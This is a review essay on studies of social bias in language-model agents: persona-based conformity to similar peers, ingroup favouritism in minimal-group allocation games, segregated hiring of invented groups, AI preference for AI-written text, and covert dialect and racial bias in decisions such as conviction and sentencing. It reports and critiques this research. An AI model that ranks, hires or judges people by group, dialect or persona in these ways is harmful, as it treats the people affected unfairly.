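*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, here language models playing a persona and responding to other personas, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Unlike a prediction of a stranger's sadness, an answer to these questions can be proven wrong. The subject agent first answers a question alone. It then sees the answers of two peers, each described in one sentence, and chooses a final answer from one correct and two false options.

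The researchers group peers by how closely their personas resemble the subject's, without using a shared group name. A language model writes six variants of the subject's description, ranging from "almost same" to "completely unrelated", and the researchers assign them similarity values from 1.0 down to 0 in steps of 0.2. Peers at 0.6 or above form the ingroup, and peers at 0.4 or below form the outgroup. In the example prompt, the subject is a 35-year-old software engineer, the similar peer is a 34-year-old data scientist and the dissimilar peer is a 28-year-old artist.

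In one test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's answer more often than the dissimilar peer's. The difference was 4.3 percentage points when the peers' similarity values were 0.2 apart and 20.8 points when they were 1.0 apart. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was 35.5 points at the widest separation. Hiding the peers' descriptions brought the preference closer to zero, so the descriptions accounted for much of it.

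In another test, one of the two peers was right. When the peers' similarity values were furthest apart, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly if the similar peer was right, but only 58.0% if the dissimilar peer was right. In some of the 42% it got wrong in the second case, it may have chosen the false option that neither peer recommended. It scored 52.8% when both peers were wrong, so a correct answer from a very different peer raised its score by only about five points. When the similarity values were 0.2 apart, accuracy was nearly the same whichever peer was right (72.9% against 71.9%).

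The data give less support to the title's suggestion that agents give up a truth they already had. Lei and colleagues write that they analysed only questions the subject had answered correctly alone, but their figures for a test with a single peer don't fit that description. GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer in 38.3% of those MMLU-Pro trials, yet its error rate rose by only 20.1 points. If it had been right every time beforehand, its error rate would have risen by at least 38.3 points, so the trials must have included many questions that it got wrong anyway.

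Copying a similar peer when guessing is a less serious fault than abandoning a correct answer. Guessing would also fit their finding that, across the 57 subjects of MMLU, an easier set of exam questions, GPT-4o's preference for similar peers tended to be stronger where its unaided accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.70).

The single-peer test also shows that similarity was only part of the influence. GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer in 38.3% of trials and a dissimilar peer's in 30.8%. The standard prompts demanded an answer without reasoning, so models that reason first may behave differently. One remedy was to tell models to judge answers by factual correctness and disregard who gave them. It reduced the preference for similar peers more than two longer procedures did.

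### Bias or imitation

A model given a Republican persona is following its instructions when it agrees with Republican statements. It may agree because it tends to favour any group it speaks for, or because it has learned what Republicans usually write. Both explanations predict the shifts that Dong and colleagues found, so we can't tell from them which is correct.

A comparison with real members of the group can at least show whether the imitation is accurate. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) ask whether a persona answers as a member would or as an outsider imagines a member would. They used a Pew Research Center survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Their hostility gap is the difference between the ratings a party gets from its own members and from its opponents. Among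 the human respondents, the gap was 1.63 for the Democrats and 1.61 for the Republicans. Base models given short demographic personas produced gaps of at most 0.69. When the personas were long life stories in the form of interviews, the gaps were between 0.70 and 1.32, still smaller than among people.

With a more elaborate persona method, GPT-4o came nearer to the human gaps, at 1.26 and 1.49, and roughly matched the average partisan. But its answers varied only about half as much as people's, so it understated how much partisans differ from one another.

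Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, found an error in the other direction. They built personas from respondents' answers to a 2020 US election survey and had the resulting agents rate both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between the agents' ratings of their own party and the opposing one was 15 points larger than among the respondents. Removing lines such as "You hate Donald Trump" from the personas reduced the gap to the respondents' level. Even then, the agents described their opponents almost uniformly as hypocritical, selfish and mean until the researchers also removed the party label. No version of the persona matched all the human benchmarks. The main results are for GPT-4o mini, and other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, behaved similarly.

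Personas can therefore understate or overstate partisan feeling depending on the model and the prompt, which makes a persona score poor evidence of a fixed level of bias in the model. Prama and colleagues' conservative personas were more hostile than their liberal ones, but it is unclear whether real conservatives and liberals differ in this way. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study of politically engaged Twitter users in which 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals, but they also cite a field experiment in which both sides preferred their own equally.

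Researchers need questions that a group's members and outsiders answer differently to distinguish a stereotype from a faithful imitation. For example, partisans tend to overestimate how willing their opponents are to subvert democracy. If a Republican persona's answers matched what Democrats expect rather than what Republicans report, the model would be repeating an outsider's stereotype. To distinguish imitation from a general habit of favouring the assigned group, researchers need groups that no one has written about, such as groups with meaningless names.

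*Truth or Tribe* leaves the question open, because people also trust those who resemble them. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their agents with people. A direct comparison would give human participants the same questions and peers, and test whether people follow similar peers about as often as the agents do.

How much the distinction matters depends on what the user wants. A researcher who uses personas to predict survey answers needs accuracy, so leaving out a group's real prejudices is as much of a failure as inventing them. But someone who chose a persona for its tone and then asks a factual question has no use for its prejudices, even if they are realistic.

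The distinction may not matter to the people affected by an answer. Suppose a company gives its assistant a local nationality to suit its customers, and uses it to rank complaints by how upset each writer seems. If the model behaves like Llama-3.1-8B, foreign customers will wait longer, whether or not the ranking matches how local people would judge the complaints. The company could check for this by ranking the same complaints without the persona and seeing which customers' complaints change position.

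## How agents treat arbitrary groups

Messi Lee invented two groups, the Kappas and the Tilons, for a simulation with language models. No text by real Tilons exists, so a model that favours its fellow Tilons can't be imitating them. The minimal group experiment suits such invented groups, and it is easy to convert to text because its participants knew little about the people they allocated rewards to.

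### The allocation task as a prompt

Researchers adapt the experiment by running many copies of a language model as agents. Each prompt assigns the agent to a group and describes two recipients, and the agent divides points between them. Most adaptations keep the meaningless group names, but Lei and colleagues grouped agents by similarity of persona. A model retains nothing between calls unless the prompt repeats it, so a researcher controls all the information the agent receives and can repeat a decision with only the group names removed.

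Lee tested agents with a single allocation of points in *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026). According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), the agents were sorted into arbitrary groups and favoured their own, though they had never dealt with the recipients. They lost nothing by giving points.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, stayed closer to the original format. They told 64 agents running GPT-4o mini that they were students at the same school, split them into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways of giving points to two other students. In one set of options, column 7, the middle one, gave both students 12 points, and each column to the left gave the first student one point more and the second one point less. When both students belonged to the same group, the average choice was about column 6.9. When only the first belonged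 to the agent's group, the average was column 4.17, or roughly 15 points for the ingroup member and 9 for the outgroup member.

The agents also favoured their own group when this lowered the combined total of points. In another set of options, column 7 left both students at zero, while column 5 gave the ingroup member 4 points and took 5 from the outgroup member. The average choice was 4.67. Brewer reported that people become much less biased when they hand out penalties, but GPT-4o mini showed no such reduction. The prompt also gave the agents a possible motive unrelated to identity, because each agent's own outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. An agent that expected its group to favour it might have favoured the group in return.

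Wang and colleagues then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The bias disappeared in all three sets of options. In the first set, the average choice was 6.72 when one student was human and one was an agent, and 6.91 when both belonged to the same group. GPT-4o mini didn't treat humans worse in this test, despite the paper's title. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn a norm of fairness toward humans that overrides their group bias. This explanation is plausible, but no humans took part, and the division between agents and humans isn't arbitrary.

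### Five hundred turns with visible labels

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) studied repeated interactions between agents. Each simulation had ten agents called Kappas and ten called Tilons. At every turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and chose to compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Each action changed a trust score between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount, such as 0.15 for a compliment and 0.20 for cooperation. Agents could see their own trust scores when they chose. Lee ran six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times in each condition.

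When the prompts did not show group labels, average trust in the ingroup and the outgroup differed by less than 0.01 in every model. When the prompts showed them, average trust was higher for the ingroup by 0.014 in OLMo and 0.100 in Qwen3, with the other four models in between. Even the largest gap is smaller than the effect of one compliment. But that gap was still growing when the simulations stopped after 500 turns among 20 agents, which is only about 25 actions per agent.

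The gap came from kindness that agents withheld from the outgroup. Qwen3 complimented ingroup partners 14.6 percentage points more often than outgroup partners and cooperated with them 15.8 points more often. Multiplying by the trust values gives

0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20 ≈ 0.054

more trust per meeting with an ingroup partner, which is the figure Lee reports. Criticism and gossip did not increase in any model when labels became visible. This fits Brewer's distinction between favouring one's own and harming others. It also means that someone who only counted compliments and criticisms in the logs would miss the bias, as Lee points out, because it lies in who received them.

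A third condition tested whether scarcity makes the bias worse, as realistic group conflict theory might suggest. Each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in ten of its own turns. The trust gap shrank in all six models. This is weak evidence against the theory, because each agent had a separate limit and the groups were not competing for anything. The simulation also replaced any action over an agent's limit with a neutral one, which would narrow the gap by itself.

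Lee's prompts with visible labels showed the agent both the group names and its record with each partner. A bias that builds up there could come from the names, the record, or both.

### What changes when giving has a cost

Chen designed an experiment to separate these influences. Eight agents running the same model form two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log records who gave what to whom, and by the end each agent has about thirty entries. Each agent then makes several test decisions, each in a separate call, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they include the log or the group names.

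Favouritism is the number of points the ingroup candidate gets minus the number the outgroup candidate gets, so it runs from −10 to 10. The label effect, which Chen calls the cue effect, is the favouritism that a visible group name produces alone. The history effect is what the log adds to it:

label effect = favouritism (names, no log) − favouritism (no names, no log)

history effect = favouritism (names and log) − favouritism (names, no log)

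Chen measured both effects in two versions of the task. In the free version, the agent has to give away all ten points. In the costly version, it may keep as many as it likes. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini:

| Version | Label effect | History effect |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 6.23 | 0.42 |
| Costly | 1.84 | 3.77 |

If the agent divides points evenly when it sees neither names nor the log, a label effect of 6.23 means the name alone produces a split of about 8.1 to 1.9. Ten rounds of history add almost nothing to that gap. When the agent can keep points, the name produces a lead of less than two points, and history adds nearly four more.

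Adding the two effects gives total favouritism of 6.65 in the free version and 5.61 in the costly one, so after ten rounds the agents favoured their group by similar amounts in both. The versions differed much more in how the agents treated people they knew nothing about.

Chen argues that a model is invited to act out its group membership when it has no points of its own at stake, and that it mostly stops doing so when favoring its group means giving up points. The effects of small changes to the prompt support this. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced the share of 10–0 splits from more than half to a quarter, and adding an option to keep points reduced it to zero.

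However, the label effect fell from 6.23 to about 2.6 partly because agents had fewer points to give. When they had the option to keep points, they kept about four. Dividing the remaining six in the same proportions as before, 81% to 19%, would produce a label effect of about 3.7, so having less to give could account for more than half of the drop.

The same problem affects the history effect, because history also made agents more generous. Agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a log, depending on the model, but nearly all the models kept less than 3 with one. Suppose an agent always gives the ingroup 80% of the points it gives away. Its favouritism is 1.8 if it gives away three points and 5.4 if it gives away nine, although its preference between the groups hasn't changed. Comparing the share of those points that each group receives would avoid this problem. The costly task does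 show that a label alone shifts few points between the groups, but it is weaker evidence that the label hardly affects how agents divide the points they give away.

Chen's figures for other models show how widely the pattern holds:

| Model | Free: label effect | Free: history effect | Costly: label effect | Costly: history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
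| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the history effect in the costly task was between 2.4 and 8.1 points and larger than the label effect. GPT-6 Astra and two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, had history effects below one point. The history effects in the free task are low partly because of a ceiling effect. GPT-5.6 Terra already gave nearly everything to the ingroup based on the name, so history could add little.

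### Fresh names and scripted histories

Favouritism often persisted when Chen hid the group names but left the log in place. An agent might have developed a preference for its group, or it might be using the log's record that A7 was generous and A2 was not. To test which, Chen gave the same two candidates new random names that didn't appear in the log. With group names hidden, favouritism then fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5, so these agents had been using the candidates' names to recognise individuals from the log.

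When group names were visible, the new names made little difference. Agents also favoured newcomers who carried their group's label but had never given anyone anything. In GPT-4.1 mini, this preference was 3.49 points stronger with a history than without one. Agents therefore use the label to apply what they have seen of a group to members they don't know.

To test what agents learn from the log, Chen replaced it with invented logs. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group favoured itself, but the ingroup candidate had given this agent 0 to 2 points each time and the outgroup candidate had given it 8 to 10. The table shows the agents' favouritism afterwards in the costly task, with group names hidden when they chose.

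| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Ingroup candidate was stingy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Agents running all 18 models favoured the other group after watching their own group do so. The arithmetic problem with the history effect doesn't affect this result, because greater generosity can't produce a negative score. The result is also hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for the ingroup.

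In live societies, GPT-6 Astra split the points 5–5 in 590 of 592 replies, and it would have seemed unbiased on that test alone. But it favoured its own group by 5.61 points after reading a log in which groups favoured themselves. Every Astra agent in the live societies began by splitting evenly, so none of them saw any other behaviour to copy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. A company that deploys either model among other companies' agents can't assume that it will stay even-handed.

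Claude Opus 5.5 followed its group when the group favoured outsiders, but hardly at all when the group favoured itself. Chen suggests that the model has a built-in tendency to avoid favouring its own group.

### How well conformity explains the results

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed, extend it to strangers based on their group label, and set it aside when they know enough about an individual. The scripted histories are good evidence that observed behaviour drives the favouritism, but it is less clear whether "conformity" is the right word for it.

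Agents may favour their own group to repay generosity rather than to conform. When each group favours itself, the ingroup members are also the ones who gave the agent the most, so repayment and conformity predict the same choice. In the script where they predicted different choices, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, and the four smallest sided with the group. Repayment can't explain the favouritism toward newcomers, who had given nothing, unless the agent expects them to be as generous as the rest of their group.

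In another control, Chen showed agents only their own past allocations, which had favoured the ingroup. Most models continued to favour it, GPT-4.1 mini by 5.07 points, even though the log showed nobody to conform to or repay. A simpler explanation is that language models learn in training to continue patterns in the preceding text, which would account for much of this behaviour. GPT-6 Astra is an exception, since its own past choices moved it by only 0.23 points and other agents' choices by 4.96. Conformity seems to describe Astra's behaviour well, but that of the other models less exactly.

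Chen also tested predictions about new situations. In one, two members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. Fifteen rounds after the targeting ended, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism toward its group was 2.3 if nobody had responded, 6.1 if the culprits had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. If agents conform to their group, the reprimand should work best, because it shows what the group does. Chen also predicted that an agent would treat its group better after one member won a prize and shared it, but this changed only how the agent treated the winner. Chen's explanation, that agents infer a norm only from repeated behaviour, is reasonable but came after the result.

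Sensitivity to prompt wording is a more serious limit. GPT-4.1 mini showed the pattern most clearly, but its history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose with the same information. Nine stronger models kept a history effect above 2 points in all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for those. Each result rests on only four to eight societies, but the main effects are large compared with the variation between societies, so chance is a smaller concern than the choice of prompt. Fifteen of the 18 models come from OpenAI, and Chen ran only some of the tests on the three Claude models.

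### Whether agents recite known experiments

Descriptions of the minimal group experiments are common in the textbooks and websites that models learn from. An agent asked to choose allocations for two meaningless groups may recognise the experiment and reproduce its well-known result. Chen cites Barrie and Törnberg's argument that such behaviour in groups of agents can't be distinguished from the effects of leaked training data.

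Chen replies that an agent reciting minimal group theory would not start favouring the outgroup because its own group did. This is a strong answer for the history effect, but it doesn't cover the label effect in the free task, where recitation is most likely because the task most resembles the original. After Chen deleted one sentence about receiving nothing, 10–0 splits dropped sharply, as one would expect if some models were responding to a familiar set-up.

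Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the objection more directly on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and they used either the textbook groups, admirers of Klee and Kandinsky, or nonsense names assigned by a coin flip. When the prompt named the experiment, favouritism was about 22–25% of the available points for the textbook groups and 13–15% for the invented ones, excluding prompts that gave the model a disagreeable personality. The larger effect for the familiar groups suggests that recall contributes something, and the remaining effect suggests that the bias doesn't depend entirely on memory of those particular groups. These figures don't cover the routine-task prompts, so they can't show whether naming the experiment made the model more biased.

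The model also refused to answer quite often, which makes the comparison less reliable. When the model had no persona, naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% for the textbook groups and lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% for the invented ones. If the missing replies would have been more or less biased than the rest, the averages are off by different amounts in each condition.

Naming an experiment in the prompt can change how a model behaves. Bose gave the same model a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which the other participants all give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. Two Llama models hardly changed their behavior when the experiment was named. Researchers who want to know how agents behave outside the laboratory should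 probably leave the experiment's name out of the prompt.

### New biases from early luck

Chen's scripted logs contained a real pattern, but models can also infer patterns from chance outcomes. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models fill 40 jobs in an imaginary city. Each job had four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the model learned whether the hire had succeeded, and earned a point if so. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model didn't know that.

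The jobs fell into four classes, with doctors in one and janitors in another. For each group, Wu and colleagues calculated the entropy of its hires across the classes, a measure of how evenly they are spread. It is 2 bits if the hires are equally divided among the four classes and 0 if they are all in one. Their stratification index is

2 − average entropy across the groups,

so 0 means no segregation and 2 means that each group works in only one class of job. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires never come out perfectly even. Human participants scored 0.84. The leading models in the study averaged 1.39, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.79 and o3 at 1.83. In each model family, newer and larger models segregated the groups more.

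The same groups mostly ended up in different jobs from run to run, which suggests that their names didn't determine the assignments. The assignments varied between runs about as much as they did between people, so the models were building on whichever early hires happened to succeed. When nine hires in ten succeed, a model that has successfully hired a Tufa as a doctor has little reason to try another group. It loses no points by continuing to hire Tufas, but Wekis are never hired as doctors.

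The model belonged to none of the four groups, so this isn't ingroup favouritism, but it shows that a model can come to treat groups differently without a stereotype in its training data or a biased example to follow. Telling the models to be fair helped somewhat. A bonus that shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same class of job worked much better and brought nearly all the models below the score for random hiring, though Gemini remained biased. The models were good at pursuing whatever the prompt rewarded, and the original game did not reward fairness.

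### Group size

The history effect that Chen found in GPT-4.1 mini shrank from 5.95 points in societies of four agents to 3.49 in societies of eighteen, perhaps because a longer list of names makes it harder to tell which group each agent belongs to. When a group of three agents faced a group of nine, the effect was stronger in the smaller group (5.8 points versus 4.3), which Chen says agrees with Lee's one-shot study.

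Group size can have the opposite effect on other biases. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game where two agents at a time each pick one of two words, and score if they match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their populations tended to settle on "African". Among runs that reached agreement, 59.9% settled on "African" with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and effectively all with a thousand. To simulate populations this large, Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities of choosing each word for every possible memory, then had simulated agents choose according to those probabilities.

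Interaction also sometimes reversed a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one agent, or a few, can therefore give the wrong answer about a large population. The results don't show that ingroup favouritism grows with numbers, because the agents were choosing between words and didn't belong to groups.

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about group labels with a mathematical model in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each of 100 simple learning agents has one of two arbitrary labels. A biased agent overestimates its agreement with speakers who share its label and underestimates its agreement with the others. The population can split along the labels or into two camps unrelated to them, depending on how strong the bias is and how many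 agents have it.

### Preferring text written by models

If models can treat invented groups as "us" and "them", they might do the same with AI and humans. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, such as products for sale, one described by a model and the other by a person. On average, the models chose the item with the model-written description more often than human judges did.

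If the model-written descriptions were simply better, the human judges should have preferred them as strongly as the models did. Their weaker preference suggests that something about the text appeals particularly to models, but that need not be the author's group. A model assigns higher probabilities to text that resembles what it would write itself, and it may rate fluent, familiar prose more highly without treating the author as one of "us". Laurito and colleagues' result could come from a preference for either the style or the author's group, because changing the prose changed both the style and any clues to who wrote it.

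Other evidence tends to support the style explanation. When Wang and colleagues said explicitly that the other group was human, GPT-4o mini divided points evenly, whereas a model biased toward fellow AIs should have given the humans less. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) followed 33,299 chatbots on a simulated social network and found that communities formed around a shared language and, among the English-speaking bots, around similar posts. A preference for AI over humans can't explain these communities, because every member was a bot. Neither result settles what happened in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, though, since dividing points and joining communities are different tasks from choosing a product.

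A direct test would label human-written and AI-written product descriptions as "written by a person" or "written by an AI", truthfully in half the cases and falsely in the other half. The model has a group bias if changing only the label changes its choice, and a preference for style if changing only the text does. Hiding the author's identity from AI shopping assistants would remove a group bias but not a preference for style, which would give human sellers a reason to let a model rewrite their descriptions.

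## Indirect tests of bias by race, religion, nationality and dialect

A name or a dialect can reveal a person's group even when the prompt doesn't state it. Developers train chatbots not to make racist statements, but that training may not carry over to tasks that don't mention racism.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 showed little bias on a direct test but more on an indirect one. On a standard test with questions such as which of two people "didn't work hard enough to keep their job", GPT-4 correctly answered in 98% of cases that there wasn't enough information to tell. But when it had to match a Black and a white candidate to two jobs, it tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post and the Black candidate for the secretarial one. Preference tuning changes the answers to the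 kinds of question that raters saw, and it may leave older associations in place elsewhere, so this difference could arise without the model hiding anything.

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who may not admit a prejudice in a questionnaire. In the Implicit Association Test, participants sort words or faces as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. They are usually faster when a group shares a key with qualities stereotypically associated with it, even if they report egalitarian views. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, explain that some psychologists think this difference in speed reveals an unconscious attitude, while others think it reflects which things a person has often encountered together. The second interpretation is easier to apply to language models, because they learn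 from what occurs together in text.

### Pairing words with groups

Bai and colleagues turned this test into a prompt. The model gets two group terms, such as "black" and "white", and a shuffled list of words, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant. It has to write one of the two terms after each word. The score is

(share of unpleasant words paired with "black") + (share of pleasant words paired with "white") − 1,

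so 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall leaning and −1 means that every pairing defies it. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", which scores 1. If it had paired two words in each set the other way, the score would have been 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

They tested 21 stereotypes on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2, and found a bias for 19 of them. The exceptions were names of Asian and Hispanic origin. The bias was strongest for race and weakest for religion, where the models leaned slightly toward negative words for all three religions tested. Larger models tended to score higher.

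The racial bias was largest when the prompt used the word "black" and smaller when it used names of African or Arab origin. Because "black" is also a colour and appears in phrases like "a black mood", some of the effect may have nothing to do with people. The smaller effect for names is therefore better evidence of racial bias.

A weak association can also produce a high score. The prompt requires a choice for every word, so a model with a slight leaning could follow it sixteen times in a row and score 1. Because the model writes the whole list in one reply, it may also continue the pattern of its first few pairings.

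Bai and colleagues wrote a second test with the same themes to see whether the associations affect decisions. In one version, the model writes short profiles of a Black and a white preschooler entering a drawing competition, then suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The models again favoured the stereotyped choice, though less strongly than in the word test.

GPT-4 then did both tasks in one prompt. Each one-point increase in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. For example, if the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. This result probably overstates how well the word test predicts decisions in general, because the two tasks shared themes and GPT-4 had its own word pairings in context when it made the decision.

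Bai and colleagues found GPT-4 less biased when the prompt described one person and needed only a yes or no than when the model had to compare two people. With one person, it still agreed to an unfavourable role 85% of the time for members of marginalised groups and 59% of the time for others.

Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, with and without reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. These are the average scores over 15 stereotypes, which cover race, religion, gender and health:

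| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. The Claude result better isolates the effect of reasoning because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

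Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people write about causing damage and restoring peace. The models tended to pair "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. It may let a model apply what it learned about stereotypes in later training, or recognize that the task looks like a bias test. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that a model could score lower on this test and still be biased elsewhere.

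Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant benefit from reasoning. The ten models they tested had an average score of 0.61 for race, and stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions. Their finding on reasoning doesn't necessarily conflict with Apsel and Jones's experiment, in which reasoning didn't help Gemini or Llama either.

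### Judging a writer by dialect

Sociolinguists developed the matched guise technique to study attitudes to speech. Listeners hear recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers' character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the technique to text in African American English and standard American English.

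Hofmann and colleagues started with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompt never mentions race. If "lazy" is consistently more probable after the African American English version, the model associates laziness with the dialect. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since real writers of each dialect differ in what they write about as well as how they write.

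The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the prompts named the group, but all negative when the prompts only contained African American English. The models also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

Models judged defendants in two imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. In the first, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English, an odds ratio of about 1.34. In the second, a murder trial, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English, an odds ratio of about 1.30. Real courts consider more evidence than this, and dialect might matter less if the model also had a case file to read.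 The results are therefore better evidence that dialect can have a harmful effect on a decision than of how large that effect would be in a real trial.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text containing random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain their results for African American English. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, were also enough to evoke the stereotypes.

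Training on human feedback improved what the models wrote about African Americans when the group was named, but not how they responded to the dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the top adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had this training. For the dialect, the score was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which was not a significant change. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models with this training show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison does not support that claim.

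*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B on the same tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the difference grew when the prompt showed both versions together. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding about comparisons, and it matters for hiring, where a model may rank applicants against each other. However, dialect is the only obvious difference between the two texts in a side-by-side prompt, whereas real applications differ in many ways.

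Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the ratings even more unequal. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found more positive associations when they made race explicit. But the two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named a group of people rather than a dialect. A model may have learned to write positively about African Americans and still treat the name of their dialect as a sign of poor English.

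Source-framing tests can also vary the stated nationality of a text's author. The model rates the same text each time, so the writing can't explain a difference in the ratings. Whether the difference is a bias depends on the text. A reader might reasonably consider the author's nationality when judging an essay on a border dispute, but it has no bearing on whether a mathematical proof is correct.

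*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested tended to prefer standard English when continuing a text in African American English. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". This could be because the standard phrase is more common in training text, without any negative association with people who say "Imma". The matched guise test largely avoids this problem because it compares the probability of the same adjective after a text in each dialect.

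### A word test that people also took

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used word association instead of matched guise to study attitudes to a dialect. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in cities with many migrants. It borrows words from several languages; "doekoe" (money), for example, comes from Surinamese Sranan. The models received a list of Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents, and assigned each word to one of two names, one of which suggested a migration background.

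On the same scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80, Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and Qwen3-30B only 0.05. But these scores don't measure prejudice the way pairing "black" with "horrible" might, because Straattaal emerged among migrants and their children. A model that assigns "doekoe" to Mohamed may just be making a reasonable prediction about who would use the word.

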